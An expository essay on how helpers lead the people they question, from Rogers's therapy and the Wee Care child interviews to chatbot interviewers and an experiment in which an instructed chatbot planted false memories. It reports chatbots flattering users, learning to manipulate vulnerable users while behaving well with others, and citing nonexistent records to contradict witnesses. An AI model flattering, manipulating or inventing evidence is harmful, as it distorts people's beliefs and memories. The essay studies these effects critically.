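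The method was harder than it looked. A young minister learning it wrote that he was always tempted to interpret, and that clients kept asking him for a hint about what to do next. Rogers admitted that his early published cases contained "vestiges of subtle directiveness".

Reflection also requires a choice. A client might say, "My father never came to a single match, and I suppose it doesn't matter now." The counsellor can reflect the disappointment or the indifference. Both are in the sentence, but the client will probably go on talking about whichever one he hears back.

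### What the later rules share with Rogers

The neutral stance that psychiatrists adopted in 1993 is close to Rogers's acceptance, and his list of forbidden techniques would have ruled out most of what Marche Isabella and Dr X did. Rogers also saw that a professional's theory can distort a patient's story before treatment begins. He described an allergist who decided to have someone without medical training take his patients' histories, because a doctor tends to form a diagnosis too early and unintentionally make the history fit it.

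But the later rules did not adopt his ban on questions. Therapists could still ask about abuse, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists wanted them to explore their doubts with the patient and encourage a search for corroboration. Rogers instead wanted the counsellor to understand the client "as the client seems to himself", which is a poor way to find out whether something happened. A strictly client-centred counsellor would have given Holly Ramona no opinion on whether her amytal interview proved anything, so he would not have warned her that it proved nothing.

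Rogers accepted the idea of repression. He wrote that the client "can and will uncover all the repressed elements" needed for a comfortable adjustment. On this point he differed from the recovered memory therapists mainly in leaving the uncovering to the client.

Rogers was also very sure how treatment would go. Clients would first express their feelings, then become aware of attitudes they had denied, then choose new goals. He once played his students a recorded first interview and promised to play the later ones, already confident of the pattern they would follow. He took this regularity as a discovery about the forces inside clients, but it could also mean that counsellors were unknowingly encouraging every client along the same path.

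### Truax's test

In 1966 Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested this second possibility using 40 short recorded excerpts from throughout one long, successful treatment that Rogers had conducted. Raters scored what the client said on nine qualities, including insight, clarity, anxiety and concentration on a problem. They also scored how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was. If Rogers had accepted everything equally, his scores would not have depended on what the client had just said.

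Rogers responded differently to five of the nine qualities. He tended to be more empathic, warmer or less directive when the client showed insight, spoke clearly, worked on a problem, drew finer distinctions between feelings, or talked in a style like his own. He showed no such preference for the other four, which included anxiety.

Truax reasoned that if this warmth worked as a reward, the client should make more of the favoured kinds of statement as the treatment went on, while the other kinds should stay about as common. Four of the five favoured kinds increased and three of the other four did not change, so he was right about seven of the nine. If each prediction had an even chance of coming true by luck, seven or more would do so about 9% of the time. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, especially since the nine kinds overlap. Edward Murray's 1956 analysis of another of Rogers's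 treatments had found a similar pattern of approval and disapproval.

Truax's results have other possible explanations. A client who is getting better will probably become clearer and more insightful whatever the therapist does, and Truax had chosen a successful treatment. Clear statements are also easier to understand than muddled ones, so Rogers's replies to them may have sounded more empathic for that reason alone. Truax observed the sessions and did not vary Rogers's warmth, so he could not separate these explanations from an effect of reward. His sample was also very small, with only one client and one therapist.

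The results make it hard to maintain that Rogers accepted everything his client said equally, but they do not establish that his warmth changed what the client said. It is also hard to argue that clients need a therapist who prefers clients who talk like him.

Rogers's own theory explains how a therapist could unintentionally reveal a preference. A later account of it, *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, notes that therapists often convey their regard through a casual remark or an involuntary facial expression. If so, they can hardly keep that regard perfectly even. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that perfectly even warmth would not solve the problem either. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he objected that a reward always follows some behaviour and strengthens it, even if the giver intended no connection.

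In a published debate with Skinner in 1956, Rogers accepted that therapists exert some control over clients during treatment. He argued that this control leaves people freer and more self-directed afterwards. That may be true, but in defending where he led his clients, he gave up the claim that he did not lead them.

### A murmur of approval

In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, Greenspoon (1955) gave small signs of approval according to a rule to test whether they can change what people say. He asked 75 students to say any words that came to mind, one at a time, for 50 minutes. With some students, he murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun during the first 25 minutes and then stopped. These students produced more plural nouns than students who heard no murmur. With others he said "huh-uh" instead, and they produced fewer.

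According to *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, a follow-up to an early account of the experiment, the students could not report the murmur's role or the change in their own speech. Greenspoon's analysis excluded the few who had worked out the rule.

Later researchers doubted that the rest were so unaware. In 1961 Don Dulany pointed out that a student who says "diamonds" and hears "mmm-hmm" may conclude that the experimenter wants more jewels, and say "rubies" and "pearls" next. This rule is wrong but still produces plural nouns, and asking the student about plurals afterwards would not reveal it. Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike ran similar experiments with more careful questioning. Only people who had noticed which responses earned approval gave more of them, and they began to do so at about the time they noticed.

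So approval may work less by influencing patients without their noticing than by giving them a hint. A hint is still enough for therapy to go wrong. A patient who notices that her therapist becomes more attentive when she talks about her father knows he thinks the subject is important, and she may reasonably assume that he has a professional reason.

When Greenspoon made the sounds after words that were not plural nouns, both "mmm-hmm" and "huh-uh" made such words more common, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of reward. These words covered almost the whole vocabulary, so perhaps any sound showed that someone was listening and encouraged the student to carry on. Saying more plural nouns is also very different from accusing one's father, because the students had no reason to care which words they said and did not have to believe any of them. The experiment supports the claim that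 a listener can affect what a speaker talks about without asking a question, but it did not test whether the speaker comes to believe what they say.

### ELIZA

In 1966, the year of Truax's study, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist. He chose this role because it let the program appear to take part in a conversation while containing almost no information about the world.

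The script worked by matching patterns. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found the words "you" and "me", kept the word between them, and put it into a ready-made frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" Other rules swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your". When a sentence contained several keywords, the program responded to the one with the highest rank. If it found none, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier sentence it had stored.

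Most of these replies added nothing to what the user had said, so they seem to meet Rogers's standard better than Rogers did. But the script still reflected Weizenbaum's idea of what therapists care about. If a user mentioned her mother, the program asked to hear more about her family. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come to talk to the program. Much later, she describes her father and mentions bullies. The program had no rule for that word, so it retrieved her earlier statement and asked whether the bullies had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. A therapist who asked this would be suggesting a link between the father and the boyfriend. The woman had no way of knowing that the program asked only because it had run out of keywords.

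Weizenbaum thought that users themselves supplied the understanding they saw in ELIZA. If we told a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he answered "Tell me about boats", we would assume he had some purpose in asking, not that he had never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

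ELIZA never learned from its users. Its replies were no warmer to one statement than to another, except in the crude sense that some words triggered a specific question and others only "Please go on". Current chatbots can respond to almost anything with apparent understanding, and their developers have trained them on what people like to hear.

### Leading by question and leading by reward

A helper leads by question when the question supplies the content, as when Dr X asked Sara about "this abuse you suffered". A helper leads by reward when the client supplies the content and the helper responds more warmly to some of it. The two often occur together, because a client who gives the answer that a leading question implies usually gets a warm response. But a therapist who asks only open questions can still lead by reward.

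Leading through warmth is also harder to detect in a transcript than a suggestive question, because a warm reply looks harmless by itself. Truax had to compare many replies with the statements that came before them to see that Rogers's warmth followed a pattern.

*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives an example of how a chatbot might lead a user. The user describes a difficult day at work, and the chatbot replies that it was brave of them to have such an uncomfortable conversation. The user had perhaps not thought of the events as a test of courage, so the compliment adds an interpretation as well as rewarding them for telling the story. Osler warns against thinking of chatbots as non-judgemental, because they have personalities designed by developers and absorb social prejudices from their training data.

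If Rogers led his client, he led him towards insight and clarity, which Rogers valued. A chatbot that agrees with everyone has no such aim. Osler argues that users can have too much control over such a conversation, because they can get the chatbot to validate the story they prefer by choosing what to disclose and how to ask. The chatbot then agrees with the user's first guess about their own life, whatever it is, which can cause harm if the guess is a bad one.

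### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. One source is a common training method in which people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which replies people will like, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. The raters' choices influence the chatbot's replies much as the experimenter's murmur influenced what Greenspoon's students said.

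Even a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit. Suppose that a chatbot could either agree with a user's interpretation or question it, and that the two replies are otherwise equally good. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies before training and $q$ the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing reply. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the share afterwards, $p'$, is given by

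$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how firmly the developers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller value allows more change. In an invented example, the chatbot agrees half the time at first, raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the chatbot will agree about 88% of the time, even if none of the raters wanted a flatterer. If they had preferred agreement in only 45% of comparisons, the share would have fallen to about 12%. The method amplifies whatever raters prefer, so sycophancy is not inevitable.

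Real raters seem to favour agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed thousands of such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Users may not correct the problem either. In experiments reported in 2025 by Myra Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about their personal conflicts as higher in quality than less flattering ones.

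An example came in April of that year, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the other signals that kept sycophancy in check. The update contained several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

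*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, attributes sycophancy to training for "user engagement or maximum human feedback". These goals differ because feedback measures whether people liked a reply, while engagement measures whether they kept talking or came back. A reply that leaves someone anxious could earn a poor rating and still keep them in the conversation for another hour. Developers who train only on ratings may therefore produce a sycophantic chatbot without trying to increase engagement.

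The editorial also cites a 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams and colleagues as evidence that chatbots learn to manipulate people to keep them engaged. But the researchers rewarded positive feedback, and the users were simulated. Within those limits, the result is worrying. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

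For the same reason, removing suggestive questions from a chatbot's replies does not rule out leading by reward. A better check is to give the chatbot the same childhood story twice, once with the user suspecting that a parent was cruel and once that the parent was merely strict, and see whether it responds warmly to both suspicions.

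## Questioning children: from the day-care trials to chatbot interviewers

In 1985, investigators in New Jersey interviewed dozens of nursery-school children because they suspected a teacher, Kelly Michaels, of sexually abusing them. The case became one of several American prosecutions of day-care workers in that decade. The investigators used both leading questions and rewards. They taped about half of the interviews, so the courts could read what an adult had said just before a child made an accusation, which was not possible for Holly Ramona's amytal interview.

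### The Wee Care interviews

Michaels, a college student from Pittsburgh who had moved east to act, worked at the Wee Care nursery in Maplewood from September 1984 to April 1985, and nobody complained about her. Late that April, a nurse was taking a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally when he said that his teacher did the same to him at nap time. New Jersey's Appellate Division, ruling on Michaels's first appeal in *State v. Michaels* (1993), reported that a defence expert thought he meant that someone had rubbed his back. On the advice of a child-protection investigator, the authorities then interviewed almost every child Michaels could have had contact with, and the accusations soon extended far beyond temperature-taking.

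The boy had spoken without prompting, and courts generally regard such remarks as the most reliable kind. But none of the children described sexual abuse to an interviewer in free recall. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), the judges went through transcripts of interviews with 34 children and counted what the interviewers had done:

| What the interviewers did | Children (of 34) |
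|---|---|
| Asked questions that indicated or strongly suggested sexual acts | 29 |
| Asked questions that suggested nudity | 23 |
| Told the child that other children had reported "bad things" | 17 |
| Told the child that Kelly was in jail for doing bad things | 15 |

The interviewers also rewarded accusations and showed displeasure at denials. They told children they could be "little detectives" and gave mock police badges to those who cooperated.

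One boy of four and a half kept saying he had forgotten what happened. An investigator asked whether Kelly had abused him with a fork, and he said he didn't know. The investigators then told him several times that he could go if he answered. When they asked what she had used, he said, "The fork." Anyone who read only that last question and answer would think the boy had brought up the fork himself.

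Other children mostly resisted the pressure. When an investigator used dolls to go through the names of body parts, a six-year-old boy objected, "You're teaching me", and he asked several times to leave. At the end, the investigator said he would have to tell the boy's friends that the boy hadn't wanted to help them. At one point the boy seemed to show with a doll that Kelly had smacked boys with a wooden spoon, but he later said he had never seen anybody get hurt. As in the implantation studies, pressure that worked on some people had much less effect on others.

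The man who conducted most of the interviews considered the interview "in essence the beginning of the healing process" and felt responsible for relieving the children's anxiety about what had happened to them. He was therefore treating the children for harm before he had established that they had been harmed.

### Why the conviction fell

In 1988 a jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison. The Appellate Division overturned the conviction five years later, mainly because of the prosecution's expert, Eileen Treacy. She told the jury that sexually abused children typically show 5 to 15 of 32 behavioural signs, such as sleep problems and new fears. She had also given the parents a checklist of such signs and asked them to think back to a period that had ended about a year and a half earlier.

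Treacy's model included a phase in which abused children deny the abuse, so a child's denial could be counted as evidence of abuse. The judges accepted that experts may explain why an abused child might speak late or take back an accusation. But they quoted an earlier ruling that such a syndrome "does not detect sexual abuse". Treacy admitted that nearly all of the signs she relied on were common to every kind of traumatic stress. Like Marche Isabella with her figures on eating disorders, she was inferring abuse from symptoms that could have many other causes.

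The prosecutors wanted to try Michaels again, and the state's supreme court had to decide what to do about children whose memories the interviews might already have changed. In 1994 it unanimously required a hearing before any new trial, now known as a taint hearing. The judges adapted the procedure from cases about police line-ups and witnesses under hypnosis. It works in three steps:

1. The defendant must produce "some evidence" that a child's statements resulted from suggestive or coercive questioning.
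2. The prosecution must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statements are still reliable enough to use. It can point to independent signs that the child is right.
3. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury decides how much to believe. Experts may explain what the interviewers did wrong, but not whether a particular child is credible.

The judges refused to presume that children are less reliable than other witnesses. They blamed poor training and excessive zeal, not bad faith. They also warned the prosecutors to expect a "formidable" challenge, and the prosecutors dropped the case that December.

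The Appellate Division described a 1989 experiment by Alison Clarke-Stewart in which children saw an event that could look either innocent or abusive. When an interviewer contradicted what had happened, two thirds of the children changed their stories to match. Most of the others mixed the interviewer's version with their own, and only one child answered every question correctly. When a second interviewer contradicted the first, the children changed their stories again. They also repeated the interviewer's version to their parents, so a parent's testimony about what a child said at home is not independent evidence if an interviewer had already questioned the child.

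In its *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), the Committee of Concerned Social Scientists acknowledged studies that show the strengths of young children's memories. But it argued that the Wee Care interviews took place under the conditions most likely to contaminate children's reports.

*Child Witness and Presumption Authenticity after State v Michaels* argues that the taint rule creates a new barrier to children's evidence. A child who was abused can lose the chance to testify because an adult asked bad questions. But the rule does not exclude every interview that a defendant challenges. In a 2023 appeal, published by New Jersey Courts, a man invoked *Michaels* against a detective's recorded interview with a six-year-old. The trial judge had held a hearing and refused to exclude the interview, and the man had pleaded guilty.

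### The NICHD protocol

A court can throw out a bad interview only after the damage is done. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) and elsewhere therefore wrote a script for better ones, which they published in 2000. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment* concludes that this protocol has the strongest research base of any in use. A review of interview methods, *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), divides it into ten phases:

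1. **Introduction.** The interviewer says who they are and what the interview is for.
2. **Ground rules.** The child agrees to tell the truth, and learns that it is fine to say "I don't know" or to correct the interviewer.
3. **Rapport.** The interviewer gets to know the child with requests such as "Tell me about the things you like to do."
4. **Practice.** The child describes a recent neutral event in detail, such as a birthday.
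5. **Transition.** The interviewer turns to the reason for the meeting, ideally with an open prompt such as "Tell me why you came to talk to me today."
6. **Free recall.** The child describes what happened, with as little steering as possible. The interviewer may then take a break to work out what is missing.
7. **Focused questions.** The interviewer asks about important details the child has not mentioned, and follows each answer with another open prompt.
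8. **Disclosure.** The interviewer asks who else knows about the event and how they found out.
9. **Closure.** The interviewer thanks the child and asks whether there is anything to add.
10. **Neutral topic.** They finish by talking about something else.

Children are used to being questioned by adults who already know the answer, and they tend to assume that their first answer was wrong when an adult repeats a question. The Wee Care interviewers made this problem worse, and the ground rules and the practice phase address it. The practice phase also lets the child get used to doing most of the talking, whereas in Sara's therapy Dr X did most of it.

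The transition is the hardest phase to keep neutral because some children don't bring up the allegation themselves. CCCBA's *interviewing kids materials* for lawyers include a script for a similar interview, which suggests saying, "I heard that someone might have bothered you. Tell me everything about that." The prompt is open in form, but it reveals what the adult suspects. It is still much better than naming a suspect and an act, since the child has to supply both.

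According to *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases*, the first version of the protocol paid little attention to children's feelings and worked best with children who were already willing to talk. A revised version puts rapport before the ground rules and has the interviewer offer support throughout. *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* cites several studies in which more children disclosed abuse under the revised version. These studies cannot show that the additional disclosures were true, because researchers seldom know what happened in real cases.

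Added warmth could bring back the problem that Truax found in Rogers's sessions. The guidelines address this by requiring that support not depend on what the child says. The University of Washington's *Washington State Child Interview Guide* (2012) advises interviewers to "Thank child for effort, not content". An interviewer who follows this advice can be as kind to a child who reports nothing as to one who reports abuse.

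### From open prompts to suggestive questions

Interviewers rank questions by how much of the content comes from the person asking. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, summarise the usual ranking as follows:

| Type | Example | Advice | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt, or invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | Use as much as possible | The longest and most accurate answers |
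| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a game. Tell me more about that." | Use often | More about something the child has raised |
| Directive question | "Where were you?" | Use if open prompts leave gaps | Short answers, generally accurate |
| Option-posing question | "Did he hit you?" | Use only for necessary details | Very short answers and more guessing |
| Suggestive question | "He hit you, didn't he?" | Avoid | The highest risk of false answers |

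An open prompt makes children search their own memory. With a yes-or-no question, they only have to recognise a detail the adult has supplied, and they can easily guess. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that children are also less likely to answer "I don't know" to these questions. According to *A Structured Interview Protocol Improves the Quality and Informativeness of Investigative Interviews*, this evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies, because outside the laboratory researchers don't know what the child experienced.

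Recommended questions do not always make children's answers noticeably more accurate. In their own experiment with children, Sun and colleagues counted open and directive questions as recommended and all others as not recommended. Children gave an average of 1.58 correct details in response to a recommended question, compared with 0.97 for the others, but they also gave more false ones (0.18 compared with 0.12). So about 10% of the details that followed recommended questions were false, compared with about 11% of the rest.

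However, these children had just watched a short video, and nobody had a theory about it. An option-posing question does the most harm when the interviewer is wrong, because it passes the mistake on to the child. The children in Clarke-Stewart's experiment were much less accurate because their interviewers insisted on a false version of what had happened.

Interviewers often don't use open prompts, even when they know they should. *The NICHD investigative interview protocol* (Brown, Lamb and colleagues, 2013) notes this gap between practice and the guidelines, all of which recommend open prompts. Regular feedback helps, but the benefit can fade quickly once the feedback stops. Some professionals also lack background knowledge about memory. *Beliefs About Children’s Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* found that mistaken ideas about repressed memories were common among Dutch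 child-protection workers.

All these rules are for investigations, not therapy. An investigator wants an account that a court can test, usually meets the child once or twice, and should have no theory to defend. A therapist wants the patient to get better, and may have good reasons to offer an interpretation or ask a pointed question. For example, a therapist is right to ask a desperate patient, "Are you thinking of killing yourself?", even though it is an option-posing question.

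The measures still matter outside investigations because anyone with a transcript can check, without knowing what happened, whether the helper or the other person first mentioned a father, a fork or an act of abuse. This is useful for therapists, who usually can't verify their patients' pasts, and for chatbots, which produce a transcript of every conversation.

### Chatbots as interviewers

Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT with 38 university students with no training in interviewing. Their chatbot was meant to interview well, unlike the AI police interviewer that other researchers built to mislead adult witnesses. They showed 78 children aged six to eight a video, up to 90 seconds long, of a man and a child playing a game that involved taking photographs. ChatGPT then questioned 40 of the children, with an assistant typing in each answer and reading out the next question, and the students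 questioned the other 38. Both ChatGPT and the students had instructions to always try to ask open questions.

ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per interview and the students about 23. The children gave ChatGPT about two false details on average and the students about three, but the number per question did not differ significantly. ChatGPT seems to have drawn out fewer false details because it asked fewer questions. It still obtained about as many different correct details as the students (8.5 compared with 7.5), roughly a tenth of those in the video.

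The share of recommended questions was also about the same, at 29% for ChatGPT and 27% for the students. But nearly all of ChatGPT's recommended questions were directive, such as "What did they photograph?" Only one of its 435 questions was open, compared with 27 of the students' 872. About 63% of its questions were closed, despite its instructions. Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was competent at forming questions that follow the guidelines, which is generous, because it did about as well as people who had never learned to interview.

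Järvilehto and colleagues tested GPT-4, a later model, in two ways. In the first test, they took 100 excerpts from four interviews about suspected abuse, each ending with something the child had said, and asked for the next question. They gave the same task to 60 psychologists and to Llama 2, a model that can run on a local computer. GPT-4 seemed to win easily, but only after the researchers had rewritten its instructions:

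| | Open prompts | Option-posing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, same instructions as the psychologists | 10.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4, rewritten instructions | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, same instructions as the psychologists | 0.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2, rewritten instructions | 18.0% | 4.9% |

The rewritten version explained less and gave more examples of good and bad questions. The test shows that developers can greatly change how a chatbot asks questions by changing a page of instructions, at least when it only has to ask one question at a time. It does not show that GPT-4 is a better interviewer than a trained psychologist, because the psychologists did not get a second attempt, could not look back at their instructions while they worked, and had no special training in interviewing children.

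In the second test, GPT-4 conducted 16 full interviews of about ten minutes each with computer-simulated children, and the researchers compared them with earlier interviews by psychologists, police officers and students. GPT-4 asked an average of 17.69 non-recommended questions per interview. Untrained students asked 8.75, professionals who had received feedback on practice interviews asked 6.81, and professionals without that feedback asked 14.50, which was not significantly fewer than GPT-4.

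GPT-4 easily strayed from the subject. When one simulated child said that she loved the film *Madagascar*, it asked how she felt when she watched it, and the conversation moved on to penguins. Each simulated child had nine relevant details to reveal. GPT-4 obtained 1.56 of them on average, compared with 5.38 for the professionals who had received feedback. It also elicited the fewest false details, but mainly because many of its interviews never reached the suspected abuse.

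Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that this comes from training chatbots to be helpful assistants, which respond to what the user brings up rather than pursue aims of their own. That is a serious fault in an investigation, but it may be a virtue when an adult wants to talk about her day. Carl Rogers would also have let her change the subject. The same habit becomes a problem if she starts with a mistaken suspicion, because the chatbot will follow her lead on that too.

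The software gave the simulated children true details to reveal in response to recommended questions and sometimes false ones in response to others, so the test could not have shown that the ranking was wrong. A program classified GPT-4's questions, whereas people had classified the human interviewers' questions. In a check, human coders agreed with the program on 76.5% of the questions.

*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (January 2026) again studied real children, and tested rapport separately from questioning. In the first experiment, either an LLM or a person built rapport with each child, and then every child answered the same questions about an event they had witnessed. Children who had talked with the LLM said more and remembered more accurately, though they liked both kinds of interviewer equally. In the second experiment, the rapport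 phase was the same for everyone and the interviewers chose the questions. The LLM asked fewer questions and used fewer open prompts than trained interviewers. Each of its questions drew out more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event.

The second result is a reason for caution, because getting the central parts wrong is worse than misremembering a detail such as the colour of a hat. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary by a co-author's institute, recommends that AI support trained interviewers, not replace them. The first result is more encouraging for chatbots that help people talk about themselves, because it suggests that friendliness can help people remember, provided that it comes before the questions and does not depend on the answers.

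Newer models may do much better. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023, and Järvilehto and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Developers have replaced both several times, and current models are far better at pursuing a goal through a long task, which GPT-4 failed to do with the simulated children. But greater ability does not make a chatbot's questions less leading. A model that pursues a subject more persistently could also press a wrong idea harder, as the Wee Care investigators did.

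### Counting question types by computer

New models appear faster than researchers can recruit children and code transcripts by hand. *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony* offers a quicker way to measure how an interviewer asks questions. Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort what interviewers say into open prompts, questions with words such as "where" and "who", option-posing questions, and remarks that are not questions. They used 351,920 utterances from 1,435 interviews and 416 trial testimonies in Los Angeles, all concerning suspected sexual abuse of children.

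The program's codes matched those of human coders for 95% of 52,354 utterances that were new to it, with a kappa of 0.93. The program codes an interview in less than a minute, while a person needs between half an hour and several hours.

New coders then re-examined the cases in which the program and the original coders had disagreed, without knowing which codes came from the program. They agreed with the program in 59% of these cases and with the original coders in 38%. After these corrections, agreement rose to 98%. That figure is probably a little high, because nobody re-examined the cases in which the program and the original coders had agreed, and they may both have been wrong. Still, the program is at least as reliable as the people who usually do this work.

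The human coding also shows that the types of questions children were asked differed greatly by setting. In the interviews, 25% of the utterances were option-posing questions and 9% were open prompts. In court, where lawyers asked the questions, the figures were 61% and 2%.

The program does not identify suggestive questions. Szojka and colleagues explain that most suggestive questions are also option-posing, so the number of option-posing questions gives a rough indication of how many are suggestive. But they give the example "How did he touch you?", which is an ordinary follow-up if the child has already mentioned touching and a suggestive question if not. The program would give it the same label either way. It would also miss the worst feature of Dr X's question about what Sara remembered "of this abuse you suffered", which is that it assumes the abuse happened.

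To catch such questions, a program would have to compare each one with everything the person had already said and mark any detail the interviewer introduced. As a step in this direction, Szojka and colleagues suggest coding the answers as well and recording which details came from the child. Current LLMs can read a whole conversation at once, so this should be feasible, but someone would first have to test it against careful human judgements. It would also need testing on adults' conversations with chatbots, which differ from a child's interview with a detective.

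The program would not detect interviewers who lead children by rewarding certain answers either, because it classifies supportive remarks such as "You are being very clear" as non-questions, along with greetings and instructions.

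## Chatbots that misled witnesses

Researchers at MIT, working with Elizabeth Loftus, built a chatbot to mislead adult witnesses. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the first experiment on whether a conversation with an LLM can create false memories.

### A chatbot posing as a police interviewer

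The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. Participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes, and the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions at this stage. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the fourth got them from a chatbot that also used an LLM, GPT-4, to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

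Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. After another break, everyone answered a new set of questions, five of them about the false details, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 to those five questions as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again.

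The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group reported having seen:

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the LLM group reported significantly more false details than any other group, over three times as many as the group without questions and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. Summaries of the experiment usually give these ratios. A week later, the ratios had fallen to 1.8 and 1.3, and the LLM group differed significantly only from the group without questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable, because the number of false details hardly changed in either chatbot group. But the LLM group's lead over the survey group had halved, and groups of about 50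 are too small to show whether a real difference remained.

The rate of false memories in the group without questions almost doubled in a week, although nobody had misled them. However, they had answered the researchers' test on the first day. The test question "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" suggests a car to someone who had not heard that there was one, so taking the test may have caused some of the false memories recorded a week later.

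### What GPT-4 had instructions to do

GPT-4 made its misleading comments because the researchers had told it to treat the five false details as facts. If a participant accepted one, it was to use a phrase such as "in line with the evidence". If a participant rejected one, it was to use a phrase such as "not consistent with what most people said". Four times out of five, they also asked it to confirm the event in detail.

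In one conversation, the chatbot asked whether a customer had got down on the ground when threatened by "the robber with the tattoo". None of the robbers had a tattoo, and the participant said they weren't sure there had been such a robber. The chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have." It added that the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

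When a witness correctly doubted that there had been a tattoo, the chatbot contradicted the witness and cited records that did not exist. Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in their results, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there might not have been a tattoo. What this chatbot did is closer to how Holly Ramona's therapists answered her doubts, or how the Wee Care interviewers cited other children's reports.

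The LLM chatbot also rewarded participants for accepting its suggestions. When one participant agreed that there had been a car, it called their attention to detail "commendable" and speculated that the camera had filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without praise or speculation, and its result did not differ significantly from the survey's. Most of the LLM's additional effect therefore probably came from its comments rather than the chat format.

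*Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, an article in The Atlantic, quotes Loftus as saying, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." A person can give the same feedback, and Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confirming witnesses' answers increased their false memories. They also cite one in which a social robot misled people about as much as other people did. Their own experiment had no human interviewer, so it does not show that an LLM misleads witnesses more than a police officer with the same instructions would.

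### What the 36.4% measures

People in the LLM group reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details, which is 36.4% of answers, not of people. The paper's abstract gets this right, but its results section at one point describes the figure as the percentage of users who were misled. Flam's newspaper column *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* takes it to mean that about a third of participants remembered the robbers coming by car, but an average over five questions doesn't show how many people remembered the car.

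The share of people who reported at least one false detail must have been much higher than 36.4%. The paper does not give it, but it does give the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differed, which was 1.24. If $X$ is the number of false details a person reported, then

$$P(X>0) \ge \frac{(\text{mean})^2}{(\text{mean})^2 + (\text{standard deviation})^2} = \frac{1.82^2}{1.82^2 + 1.24^2} \approx 0.68$$

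At least two thirds of the group therefore accepted one or more of the false details.

It is less clear how many of them remembered seeing what they reported. The questions asked what people had seen, but a participant who had just read that police records mentioned a tattoo could tick "yes" because they believed the records. As with the nonexistent Fortuyn footage, some of those who said yes may have believed the detail without remembering it. Chan and colleagues did not ask participants to distinguish remembering from believing.

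They also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the LLM group as in the group without questions (1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the average could be 0.48 only if the researchers included zeros for answers that did not count as false memories. The measure therefore reflects both how many false memories people had and how sure they were of them. Confidence in true memories averaged about 2.2 in every group.

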